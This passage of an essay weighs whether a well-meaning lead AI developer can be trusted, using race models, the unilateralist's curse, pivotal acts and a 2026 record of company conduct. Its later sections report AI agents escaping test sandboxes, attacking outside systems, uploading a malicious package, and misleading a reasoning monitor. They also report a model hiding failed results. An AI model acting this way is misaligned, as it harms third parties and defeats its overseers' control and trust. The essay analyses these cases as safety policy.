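The company could also appeal to Estlund's view that people can come under an authority they never accepted if refusing it would have been morally wrong. Perhaps it is wrong to refuse a safe cure for almost everything. But Estlund applies this only to duties to obey, not to interference with people or their property. If you wrongly refuse to lend me your car, I still may not take it. Switching on a superintelligence is more like taking the car, because it would change people's lives whether or not they obeyed anyone. And people who cannot tell a sound proof from a faulty one do nothing wrong by refusing.

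So the company should wait, and make its proof easier to check in the meantime. It could show everything in confidence to experts chosen by the government, without having to teach everyone alignment theory. The public could rely on those experts as patients rely on drug reviewers they have never met, because both answer to a government that voters can replace. The company could also write the proof in a form that a computer can check step by step, although people would still have to judge whether the assumptions fit the real AI. It would have good reason to doubt itself if it could not convince even one competent outsider.

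The answer could change if waiting were likely to be fatal. A neighbour may break down a door to put out a fire without asking the owner. Similarly, a company with a sound proof might be justified in acting first if a careless rival were about to release a lethal AI. But the neighbour leaves when the fire is out, and the owner can still take him to court. To have the same excuse, the company would have to use its AI only to stop the danger, then let the public judge its actions and switch the AI off if they wanted to.

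## Would good intentions survive a race to superintelligence?

A company can wait for outsiders to check its proof only if no competitor is close behind, so the size of its lead may matter as much as its intentions.

*Should AI Be Open?* (2015) makes the hopeful case with a story about two inventors. Dr. Good would hold back a superintelligence until he had done the necessary testing and safety work. Dr. Amoral would switch his on at once, so he would finish first if they were otherwise evenly matched. But the smartest researchers may see what is at stake and join Dr. Good. With a two-year lead, he could spend nearly two years on safety and still finish first.

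On this view, slowing Dr. Good down is dangerous. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* summarises an argument by the blogger Scott Alexander that criticising AI developers mostly discourages the friendliest and most careful companies, so reckless ones get there first. *Most Technologies Aren't Races* calls a win for the good guys only "second-best", but it may be the best outcome available.

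The argument works if Dr. Good has a large lead and knows what to do with the extra time. Neither is guaranteed.

### A model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) worked out how much safety a leading team can choose and still win the race. Each team in their model has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the first AI, which succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

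Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can stay behind and hope that the leader succeeds, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to it. Or it can overtake by cutting its own safety to just under *s* − Δ, which is worth almost *s* − Δ. It has no reason to overtake as long as

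*s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses Δ/*e*, capped at 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60 percent. If the leader chose a level of 0.5 instead, the follower would get a payoff of 0.25 by staying behind and almost 0.3 by overtaking, so it would overtake. With the same lead and an enmity of only 0.2, the leader can take every precaution.

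Although Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, only the follower's enmity limits how careful the leader can be in this calculation. A leader that insists on winning has to skimp on safety by the same amount whether it is generous or greedy. Dr. Good's kindness makes no difference until his lead is at least as large as his rival's enmity.

Goodwill could help if the leader were willing to let its rival win. If the leader in the example withdrew and the follower believed it had done so, the follower could take every precaution, and the chance of disaster would fall from 60 percent to zero. The leader would be better off, since a rival's safe success is worth 0.5 to it and its own risky win only 0.4. The follower would also gain by withdrawing, because racing is worth only 0.2 to it. But each would much prefer the other to withdraw, and in the model they choose their safety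 levels once, with no chance to bargain.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends their model to include a pledge by developers to give away part of any enormous profits. *Most Technologies Aren't Races* suggests that enmity should be low anyway if the AI stays aligned. It argues that even Xi Jinping would have no reason to put people in camps if nobody could revolt against him. This argument is not very reassuring, because dictators have also persecuted people who were no threat to them.

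### More teams and more information

No team can choose how far ahead it is, so Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and average over the outcomes. A high μ means that capability matters much more than skimping on safety.

If nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own, each of *n* teams has a 1/*n* chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, raises that chance by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it, so it gains ε*se*/μ. It also loses ε/*n*, because it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and its AI would now be riskier. The gain equals the loss when *s* = μ/(*en*), again capped at 1.

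Their formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 1:

| What each team knows | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 50% | 80% |
| Its own capability | 56% | 72% | 67% | 83% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 67% | 83% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous, mainly because they shrink the lead. With μ at 1, the best of two teams leads by a third on average, and the best of five by only a sixth. The exception is when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team seldom beats four others. With μ at 5 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 percent to about 1.3 percent.

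Ignorance is always safest in this model, since a team that does not know it is in a close race has less reason to cut corners. Whether it is safer for teams to know everyone's capability or only their own depends on the enmity between them and on how much capability matters.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites newer modelling in which splitting an industry among more companies shifts its resources towards speed. That supports having one developer far ahead of the rest as a protection against technical risk, but such a lead makes political risk worse.

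### What the model leaves out

Armstrong and colleagues list several factors their model leaves out, such as differences in enmity between teams and uncertainty about how safe a given design is. In *AI arms race*, an online discussion with Armstrong about the paper, a reader pointed out that developers have some incentive to be safe because an unsafe system may not work well in the real world. If precautions also improve the product, the race is less dangerous than in the model.

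The same reader suggested adding a government regulator, which is easy to do in the two-team case. If the law forbids any team to go below a safety level of 0.5, the leader with a lead of 0.2 can choose 0.7 instead of 0.4, because the follower cannot legally cut its own safety far enough to overtake. If the legal minimum is 0.8, the leader can choose total safety. So a careful leader does better under a binding rule than without one, provided that its rivals obey it and officials can measure safety.

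A more serious problem is that the model assumes every team can achieve total safety by slowing down. *Isn’t it smarter to rush ahead*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, denies that anyone can do this today. The operators at Chernobyl ignored safety manuals for a reactor whose physics people understood well, but AI researchers have no such manual. The supplement therefore concludes, as MIRI does, that it makes no difference who builds superintelligence.

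If that is right, a two-year lead gives Dr. Good two years to work on an unsolved problem, which helps only if he solves it or is willing to stop if he doesn't. His character would still affect whether he stops, so the supplement slightly overstates its point.

### When rivals can watch each other

Real developers can slow down, see what a rival does and speed up again. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two companies that can do this. Both want only profit, and safety research advances at a fixed pace. Once the more advanced company's AI gets ahead of the safety research, a disaster that would end both companies' profits could happen at any moment.

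When the risk is low, both companies race. When it is intermediate, they may either race or hold back together, depending on what each expects of the other. When it is high enough, permanent racing no longer makes sense for either company.

But the risk may have to be very high before companies slow down. Suppose that profits grow at a rate of 40 percent a year when both companies race, and that safety research moves at half their top speed. Slowing to the pace of safety research then reduces each company's profit growth by 20 percentage points. In the model's simplest case, where the danger is the same however far AI gets ahead of safety research, holding back together is in their interest only if racing would bring at least an 18 percent chance of disaster every year. Fudenberg and Koh note that companies that also cared about harm to others would find restraint easier. Good intentions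 therefore lower the risk at which a company in this model is willing to slow down.

At Davos in January 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines whether two companies with this preference would stop racing if neither could restart after stopping. If each sees immediately when the other stops, and each knows that the other is rational, both stop by a definite point. If each learns of the other's stop only after a long enough delay, they may keep racing until disaster is certain. They may also do so if each has too little trust in the other's rationality, even when both are rational and would prefer to stop.

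In the 2013 model, information made the race more dangerous because a company that learned a rival was close behind had a reason to hurry. Here it can prevent disaster, because a company that learns its rival has stopped has a reason to stop too. Unfortunately, an inspector who can confirm that a company has stopped will probably also find out how far it had got. Fast detection can even do harm when trust is moderate, because each company may prefer to let the other stop first.

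Some experimental evidence indicates that people behave in similar ways. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development in a simulated race. Those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, and participants also responded to their opponent's last move. Attitude to risk alone did not explain their choices. A game is much simpler than a company, but the result suggests that the main concern is the developer who has fallen behind.

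A sincere leader would also want to warn others about any danger it found, but a credible warning may show rivals how advanced its research is and encourage them to chase it. According to *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026), developers with the most valuable leads therefore withhold true warnings more often. The paper proposes a confidential channel that rewards developers as much as a public warning would. A regulator could run one, though the leader would have to trust officials not to leak.

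### Five groups that all mean well

A group of independent developers would not be safe even if none of them were greedy or hostile. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers several people who all want the common good and can each take some step without the others' consent. They make honest mistakes about whether the step is a good idea, so a bad step happens as soon as one person wrongly thinks it is good.

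The arithmetic is the same as for the ten companies that each relied on their own proof. If five groups could each switch on an unsafe superintelligence, and each independently has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent. If they instead followed a majority vote, at least three would have to be wrong, and the chance of that is less than 1 percent.

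The group that acts is also likely to be the one that most underestimates the danger. This weakens the case for trusting the lead developer, which may be ahead partly because it worries less than the others did. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote among only those able to act would have a similar bias, because it would leave out people who could have acquired the ability but thought it was a bad idea. They also mention the moral case for giving a vote to everyone the decision affects.

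The physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that uranium might make an extraordinarily powerful bomb, and at first vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he thought the Germans were probably working on one, so he told colleagues and set off Britain's bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after deciding he had overestimated the German threat.

Bostrom and colleagues recommend sharing evidence, holding a vote, or deferring to laws that already settle who decides. Their slogan is "comply in action, defy in thought". They add that people who can't communicate should demand stronger evidence before acting, and that the bar should rise with the number of people. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* similarly argues that people who allow for their own fallibility will act more cautiously. This would help if developers did it, but an overconfident developer lacks the modesty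 to do so.

Unilateral action has also done a lot of good. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects to using the idea to stop people from acting. Bostrom and colleagues themselves discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked secret documents about the Vietnam War although most of his colleagues would presumably have voted against the leak. The public could judge Ellsberg's decision afterwards and act on what it had learned, but it might not get that chance with a superintelligence.

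The arithmetic also counts against some kinds of regulation. If any of five agencies could veto a safe and valuable system, and each had a 10 percent chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous, they would block it 41 percent of the time. Bostrom and colleagues cite UN Security Council vetoes as an example. Wrongly blocking a superintelligence is usually less serious than wrongly releasing one, since an agency can reverse its decision to block, though delay also causes deaths.

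### Can a small team find its own mistakes?

A developer with no rivals could still make a fatal mistake without noticing. In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, Wei Dai (2025) gave this as a reason against MIRI's former plan to build a safe superintelligence, a plan Dai had opposed since 2004. Dai thinks the plan would have been bad even if alignment had turned out to be easy.

The main reason is what Dai calls "illegible safety problems", meaning hidden traps that a small team could easily miss. In Dai's view, no small team could become confident enough that it had found them all. A cautious team would therefore never switch the AI on, which would make the plan pointless, and a team that did switch it on would be reckless.

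Dai compares the problem with cryptography. Some encryption methods with published security proofs turned out to be insecure years later, even though the whole field had good reason to look for flaws. The proofs had assumed something false, such as a limit on what an attacker could do. Alignment is harder and less well understood, so Dai would want thousands of first-rate researchers to examine a solution over years or decades. A small team that relies on speed and secrecy cannot allow such a review. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing promotes secrecy, so even a developer that wants outside criticism may feel unable to ask for it.

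The mistakes could be philosophical as well as technical. Dai objects that MIRI would have built its own controversial views about morality into an AI that changed the world. Dai had asked Yudkowsky years earlier how anyone would catch his mistakes if he were the only philosopher on the team.

One commenter argued that nobody should build superintelligence, but that if someone is going to do it anyway, it might be right for a team that can align it to go first. Dai would not endorse even this, because people tend to see themselves as good and careful and others as evil or reckless. If five teams share that bias, each may conclude that it is the team that should go first. The bias also raises enmity between teams, and a team that thinks its rivals are reckless will take bigger risks to beat them. Good intentions can therefore make a race worse, possibly without the people involved ever noticing.

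Several people defended the old plan, at least in part. One said that Dai was asking too much, because an expert can know that a system is secure against certain attacks even though many amateurs wrongly believe their own systems are secure. That is true of cryptography, but experts there learned from decades of broken systems, and developers of superintelligence have no such history to learn from.

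Another defence is that MIRI did stop. A commenter on *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* quotes an old prediction by Carl Shulman, one of the three people who developed the race model, that a small, careful team would be able to abandon a design it could not show to be safe. MIRI later gave up its main research effort, so in this respect its good intentions survived. Dai replies that everyone was lucky that MIRI's ideas fell so far short, because a design that almost worked would have been much more dangerous. It is also easier to abandon a failed project than one that seems about to succeed.

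The reply most relevant to the choice between developers and governments came from a commenter, probably Steven Byrnes, who described his case as a quarter devil's advocacy. He agreed that MIRI's plan had most of the faults on Dai's list but thought they were unavoidable. He thought a more democratic project, such as an international laboratory modelled on CERN, would have a fairer procedure but do no better, and probably much worse. It would still rely on its own moral philosophy, overlook hidden problems, and put a few staff members in a position to seize power. He also argued that if it waited for the world's consent, someone else would build the AI first.

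These are strong objections to a government project but weaker ones to democratic regulation, because an outside reviewer would not have to share the builders' assumptions or hopes for the project, though the reviewer might still miss a hidden flaw.

The commenter's pessimism also depends on his belief that superintelligence will require good ideas but little computing power. If he is right, inspectors could hardly find every project, but a careful leader could not stay ahead for long either, since anyone who learned the ideas could catch up. For now, the leading companies depend on enormous data centres, which makes inspection at least possible.

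Another commenter said everyone already knew MIRI's plan was bad, but its supporters thought every other plan was worse. It is right to judge a plan against its alternatives. Dai's alternative was to delay AI and meanwhile raise the number of geniuses, for example through embryo selection. The commenter who was probably Byrnes doubted this would help, because more geniuses would speed up dangerous research as well as safety research.

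Dai also argued that MIRI's plan had predictably inspired others to join the race, including the founders of DeepMind and OpenAI. The reply was that MIRI's public warnings may have drawn attention to superintelligence, but its own attempt to build it probably worried nobody. Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, presumably expected the attempt to fail. A company in the lead would have more influence on its rivals, because they would expect it to succeed.

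### What would the winner do next?

Suppose a well-meaning developer wins and its AI is safe. Another project may still build an unsafe AI a year later. The winner could prevent this with a pivotal act, a single large action that uses its AI to stop anyone else from building a dangerous one. Yudkowsky's usual example is burning all the GPUs, the chips developers use to train AI.

In a passage quoted in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Yudkowsky argues that "There are no pivotal weak acts," meaning that an AI too weak to be dangerous is also too weak to stop every other project. A winner who wanted to prevent all later disasters would therefore need an enormously powerful AI, and would have to use it against people who had not consented.

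MIRI's later plans relied on an AI that would carry out limited tasks for its operators instead of running the world by its own judgement. Such an AI should be easier to align, but it leaves the operators in charge. An article on the idea, quoted in a comment on Dai's post, admits that the operators would face temptation for as long as they used the AI. Their good intentions would then have to last after they had won the race. Dai also doubted that burning the chips would work for long, since everyone would start making new ones the next day.

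Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, objected in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022) to AI developers even planning a pivotal act. He agreed that the world should not let unsafe projects continue after someone builds a safe AI, but denied that the first developer must stop them by force. He argued that before the developer has a superintelligence, it will probably have other surprising capabilities. It can show these to influential outsiders who did not believe in them, who can then help bring in regulation.

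Critch also thought the plan would do harm long before anyone carried it out. A company that planned to sabotage its competitors would have to hire people willing to do that, and they might distrust one another as well as outsiders. If they had a powerful AI, they would feel pressure to use it before someone stopped them. Other companies would hear of the plan from departing staff and fear for their property and even their physical safety.

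In the race model, that fear could make disaster much more likely. Suppose a rival learns that a leader with a lead of 0.2 intends to destroy the rival's computers, and the rival's enmity rises from 0.2 to 0.5. The leader's plan, though meant to prevent disaster, would raise its probability from zero to 60 percent.

Critch objected to AI companies building a way to shut down dangerous AI in an emergency, but not to humanity having one. The follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, proposed that many states and companies bring about the change in stages. For example, they might secure the internet and install devices that could use an electromagnetic pulse to disable computers running rogue AI.

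Yudkowsky replied that this sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He asked who would control the devices, how they would monitor every computer, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. He said he had talked about burning chips to be frank about how scary such plans are. He is right that a law that stops every dangerous project also needs surveillance and, in the end, force. But several governments acting in stages could notice a mistake and reverse it, and citizens could vote some of those governments out. People would have no such remedy against a company that had just disabled everyone else's computers.

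A commenter on Critch's first essay thought the underlying disagreement was about whether anyone would listen. People who expect governments to act on good evidence seldom want a company to act alone, while supporters of a pivotal act have mostly given up on persuading governments. The commenter wrote that "Humanity should do X" is "not a plan." Critch's approach needs a lead developer willing to show outsiders its most alarming results while rivals are catching up, and a government able to act on them in time.

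## What have leading AI developers done when safety was costly?

In the summer and autumn of 2026, several AI companies showed outsiders alarming results about their own models, most of which concerned mistakes the companies had made. Anyone deciding whether to trust a lead developer can learn more from this record than from companies' stated values, especially from cases where being careful meant losing time or money.

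### Why each company says it competes

Several of the leading AI companies exist because their founders did not trust whoever was ahead. In 2014 Google bought DeepMind, then the most ambitious AI laboratory. The next year Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". *An Open Letter*, by Not For Private Gain, a campaign against OpenAI's later restructuring, reprints the message. Altman, Musk and others founded OpenAI in December 2015. In 2021 Dario Amodei and several other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic because they wanted to put more weight on safety. Musk, who had also left OpenAI, founded xAI in 2023 and said that its rivals were teaching AI to lie. Mark Zuckerberg wanted Meta to compete because he thought a few companies should not control the technology,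 though he has since become more cautious about giving Meta's models away.

Wei Dai warned of this pattern, in which each team considers itself the careful one, though some of these founders may have been right about their rivals. Each new company also added a team to the race, and in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, more teams usually make disaster more likely.

Anthropic makes the most developed case for competing. Its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models argues that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. Amodei calls this strategy a "race to the top". In a reply to a critic, reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), he says Anthropic raises standards across the industry by showing that AI can be built responsibly, and that it can do this far more effectively from the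 frontier.

There is some evidence that a leading developer can influence its competitors' safety practices. Anthropic published the first detailed policy tying safety measures to a model's abilities in September 2023. OpenAI published a similar policy that December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. They would probably have paid less attention to a policy from a research institute with no product.

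However, a strong competitor also gives its rivals a reason to hurry. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed to Anthropic's deals for $500 billion of computing power and its heavy spending on using AI to speed up its own research. Amodei answered that these were ordinary business and predated his call for the industry to slow down. He is probably right, but ordinary business for a frontier company includes making AI more powerful as fast as its competitors do. After the White House accord, Anthropic commented that "you can't do safety from second place", which, taken literally, would justify almost any shortcut that kept the company in front. Amodei has since agreed that Anthropic could have handled this better.

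### OpenAI's promise to stand aside

In its 2018 charter (reproduced in AGORA, an online archive of AI policies), OpenAI expressed concern about a race late in AGI development "without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised to stop competing with and start helping any other project that shared its values, cared about safety and came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

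OpenAI's offer to stop competing with a rival and assist it is the same as withdrawing in the race model, where one team's withdrawal lets the other take every precaution. The offer was unusual for a company, but OpenAI kept the right to decide whether a rival shared its values, how close the rival was to building AGI, and what "assist" would mean.

The promise still seems to stand formally. Not For Private Gain lists it and the rest of the charter among the commitments that survived OpenAI's restructuring in 2025. But the company published new principles in April 2026, and index.vn's comparison with the charter notes that the new text doesn't mention stepping aside. In the new principles, Altman argued against concentrating power in a few companies and acknowledged that OpenAI had become a much larger force in the world, according to heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

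By 2026, the condition for OpenAI's promise to stop competing had arguably been met. Anthropic's models were about as good as OpenAI's, and some forecasters expected AI to take over AI research completely within a year or so. OpenAI kept competing. It could reply that Anthropic was not clearly ahead, or not clearly safer, and nobody outside the company has the power to rule on either point, so a government should not rely on the promise.

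### Commitments that softened

Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI changed its mission statement six times across nine annual tax filings, and that the latest version no longer mentions safety. OpenAI replied that the wording had changed "to serve the same goal", and it still talks about safety elsewhere.

The wording of a safety commitment matters less than the resources a developer devotes to it. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a new team working on how to control superintelligence. It dissolved the team ten months later, and former staff said the team had never received anything close to that share. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

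Anthropic's original safety policy committed it to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The most important change in the third version was to drop the commitment to slow down or stop on its own when it can't show that the risk is acceptable. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility. OpenAI had similarly said in April 2025 that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

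The companies withdrew their promises as their models came closer to the abilities the promises were about. They can cite the race model as a respectable excuse, because a careful developer that stops alone may hand the lead to a careless one. But they knew about their competitors when they made the promises, and a promise that companies drop once it becomes hard to keep gives the public very little protection.

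Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments from 2023 in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* The average score was 53 percent, and OpenAI scored highest at 83 percent. The average for protecting models from theft was 17 percent, with 11 companies scoring zero. The researchers could count only what companies had made public, so some of the low scores may reflect work the companies didn't disclose, and it is hard for someone deciding whether to trust a company to tell this apart from a failure to do the work.

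In the summer of 2025, a panel of experts graded seven developers for the Future of Life Institute. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+, and no company got better than a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe. The institute also campaigns, which is a reason to discount the grades a little, but the companies had not published the plans that would have earned them better grades.

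### When the models got out

In July 2026, thousands of OpenAI's agents escaped a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment for testing unreleased models. Hundreds of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that OpenAI has since acknowledged dozens more incidents, including some in which agents leaked private images from ChatGPT users. Other incidents were less serious than they first sounded. For example, agents took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission's website and posted it elsewhere without being told to.

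OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July. Nine days later, Anthropic reported three break-ins by Claude models in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and encouraged other laboratories to check their own records. It later found a fourth break-in. CNN and The Indian Express reported that Meta and Google had confirmed similar incidents and that Google's model had got into three companies' systems.

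Anthropic describes its four cases in unusual detail. In each, a testing partner asked Claude to find a piece of data hidden on a fictional network and told Claude it had no internet access. Claude did have access, because the partner had set up the test wrongly.

Claude Mythos 5 went furthest, uploading a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install software. It needed an email address to register, so it looked for cryptocurrency to buy a phone number. When that failed, it found a free email service that PyPI had not blocked. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used a password leaked by one of them to enter a real security company's database.

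Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation. To test whether it believed this, researchers restarted it from points partway through the episode and changed the evidence it saw. Stronger hints that the internet was real made it more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Another Claude model stopped on its own once it realised its target was real, but when Anthropic reran the episode, the model usually carried on.

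Anthropic first told the public that the incidents were closer to operational failures, and told Congress that they were best understood as the result of the faulty setup. It withdrew that account after a fuller investigation, and now says the models showed biased reasoning and recklessness. It had mistakenly relied on the models' own statements about what they believed. The correction is good evidence of honesty, because outsiders could not easily have forced it, but it came after Anthropic had given Congress a more favorable explanation.

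The episode is poor evidence of Anthropic's competence. Its checks before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. One type of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning also misled the monitor. Newer models did better in a simulated version of the test, taking a severely harmful action about 30 percent of the time instead of 80, but that rate is still too high for most people to trust them with such work.

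The companies ran these tests without the safeguards that their public products have, and they were deliberately testing for dangerous abilities. Anthropic also found no sign that its models had goals of their own or tried to hide what they had done. The results are still worrying for anyone who expects a lead developer to contain a superintelligence, because these models were much weaker and the companies had strong reasons to contain them.

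### Two pauses and a shelved model

OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. According to Fortune (2026), when OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August, smaller runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, were continuing, but the company was still holding back the largest runs it had planned.

The new security measures failed after about a month. On 20 September, an agent that wasn't allowed to use the internet found that it could reach a DNS resolver, the service that turns web addresses into numerical ones, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes and a person responded a few minutes later, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报. The agent escaped even though, according to the same report, OpenAI's training already penalised escapes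 of this kind.

OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models until 1 October. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company also abandoned the training run that had produced the agent and said it expected to pause again. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which OpenAI published on 23 October, says the company had built an offline copy of the resources its models need and set its strongest models to attack the barriers. The models found new routes to the internet and ways out of hardened virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software to contain a program.

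No law required either pause, and OpenAI had close competitors, so the pauses are real evidence of goodwill. But both were brief, and customers could use ChatGPT throughout. OpenAI also had so little spare computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). Chips that were not training models could serve paying customers, so the pauses may have cost less than they appear to.

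Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra probably cost more, because OpenAI had planned to release it in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*). The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November instead, but that model hid failed results when the AI Security Institute tested it. OpenAI's standard therefore stopped one model but let through another with a fault of the same general kind.

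Amodei's list of Anthropic's sacrifices includes delaying Mythos, refusing to sell to companies based in China, filtering dangerous biology requests aggressively, supporting California's AI safety law when that was politically risky, and clashing with the Pentagon. After the incidents, Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work and suspended non-essential training. Mowshowitz, who is often critical of the company, agrees that the items on Amodei's list required substantial sacrifices, though he thinks circumstances forced some of the decisions.

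Neither company has offered to slow down for long on its own. Altman told staff in September that he might coordinate a voluntary pause with rival laboratories, and Amodei has called on the industry as a whole to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh's models predict this sort of conditional restraint. It shows that the companies' leaders would like to be more careful but don't think they can be unless somebody makes their rivals do the same.

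### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report on its models up to July. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers against chemical and biological weapons. Amodei lists those safeguards among the company's costliest sacrifices for safety. The company evidently meant well and paid for the protection, but that did not prevent the gap.

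Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its estimate on a chain of four claims. Its models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they conceal. The misalignment Anthropic knows about should do little harm. Severe unknown misalignment that affects everything a model does is very unlikely. If a model did try something catastrophic, monitoring and other barriers would probably stop it in most of the cases considered. The company lists ways this argument could fail, including that models may recognise tests more often than it believes and may change suddenly in ability as they grow.

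Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed that argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk of catastrophe was low. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and gave much less credit to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

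If a model is safe because it lacks the ability to do harm, that doesn't show that it has learned to avoid harm. Anthropic's models are improving quickly, so if limited ability is the main protection, each new model weakens it. METR has doubts about the company's methods, so nobody can count on noticing when that protection is gone.

The reviewers had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, which made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. The public report alone would therefore have given readers too favourable an impression, even though Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found plenty in it that was embarrassing to the company, including a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources.

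The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication or removed any passage. It removed nothing, and METR says its conclusions did not change while Anthropic was reviewing the text. Anthropic deserves credit for letting a critical review appear. It had received similar criticism in May, when METR (2026) examined the previous risk report's section on AI that automates research and concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk.

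The best outside assessment of the developer most closely associated with safety is that its models are probably safe for now because they are not yet capable enough to be very dangerous. This is little evidence that a well-intentioned lead developer knows how to make superintelligence safe.

### Who can overrule the leaders?

OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit so that investors could not push it towards profit at the public's expense. In 2019 it needed far more money, so it created a company under the nonprofit's control. The company's first investors could earn at most a hundred times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit.

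In November 2023, four of the six members of OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave the public few details. Microsoft, the largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and any staff who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Many of them were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

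The directors may have been wrong about Altman, and they explained their decision badly. A law firm's review later concluded that they had acted within their authority but that his conduct did not require his removal. The board had full legal power to remove him but could not keep him out, because the staff and funding could move elsewhere. A board that tried to stop a nearly finished superintelligence would face opposition from people with much more to lose.

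In October 2025 OpenAI removed its cap on profits and became a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a public purpose alongside its shareholders' returns. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept about a quarter of the shares and the right to appoint and remove the company's directors, though at first nearly all the same people sat on both boards. The foundation's safety committee can halt a release. But according to Not For Private Gain, the nonprofit would no longer govern any AGI that OpenAI developed, as it would have under the earlier arrangement.

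The attorneys general of California and Delaware, both elected, could have blocked OpenAI's restructuring, and they used that power to impose 20 requirements that they can enforce. These requirements are the part of OpenAI's structure that its leaders would find hardest to change.

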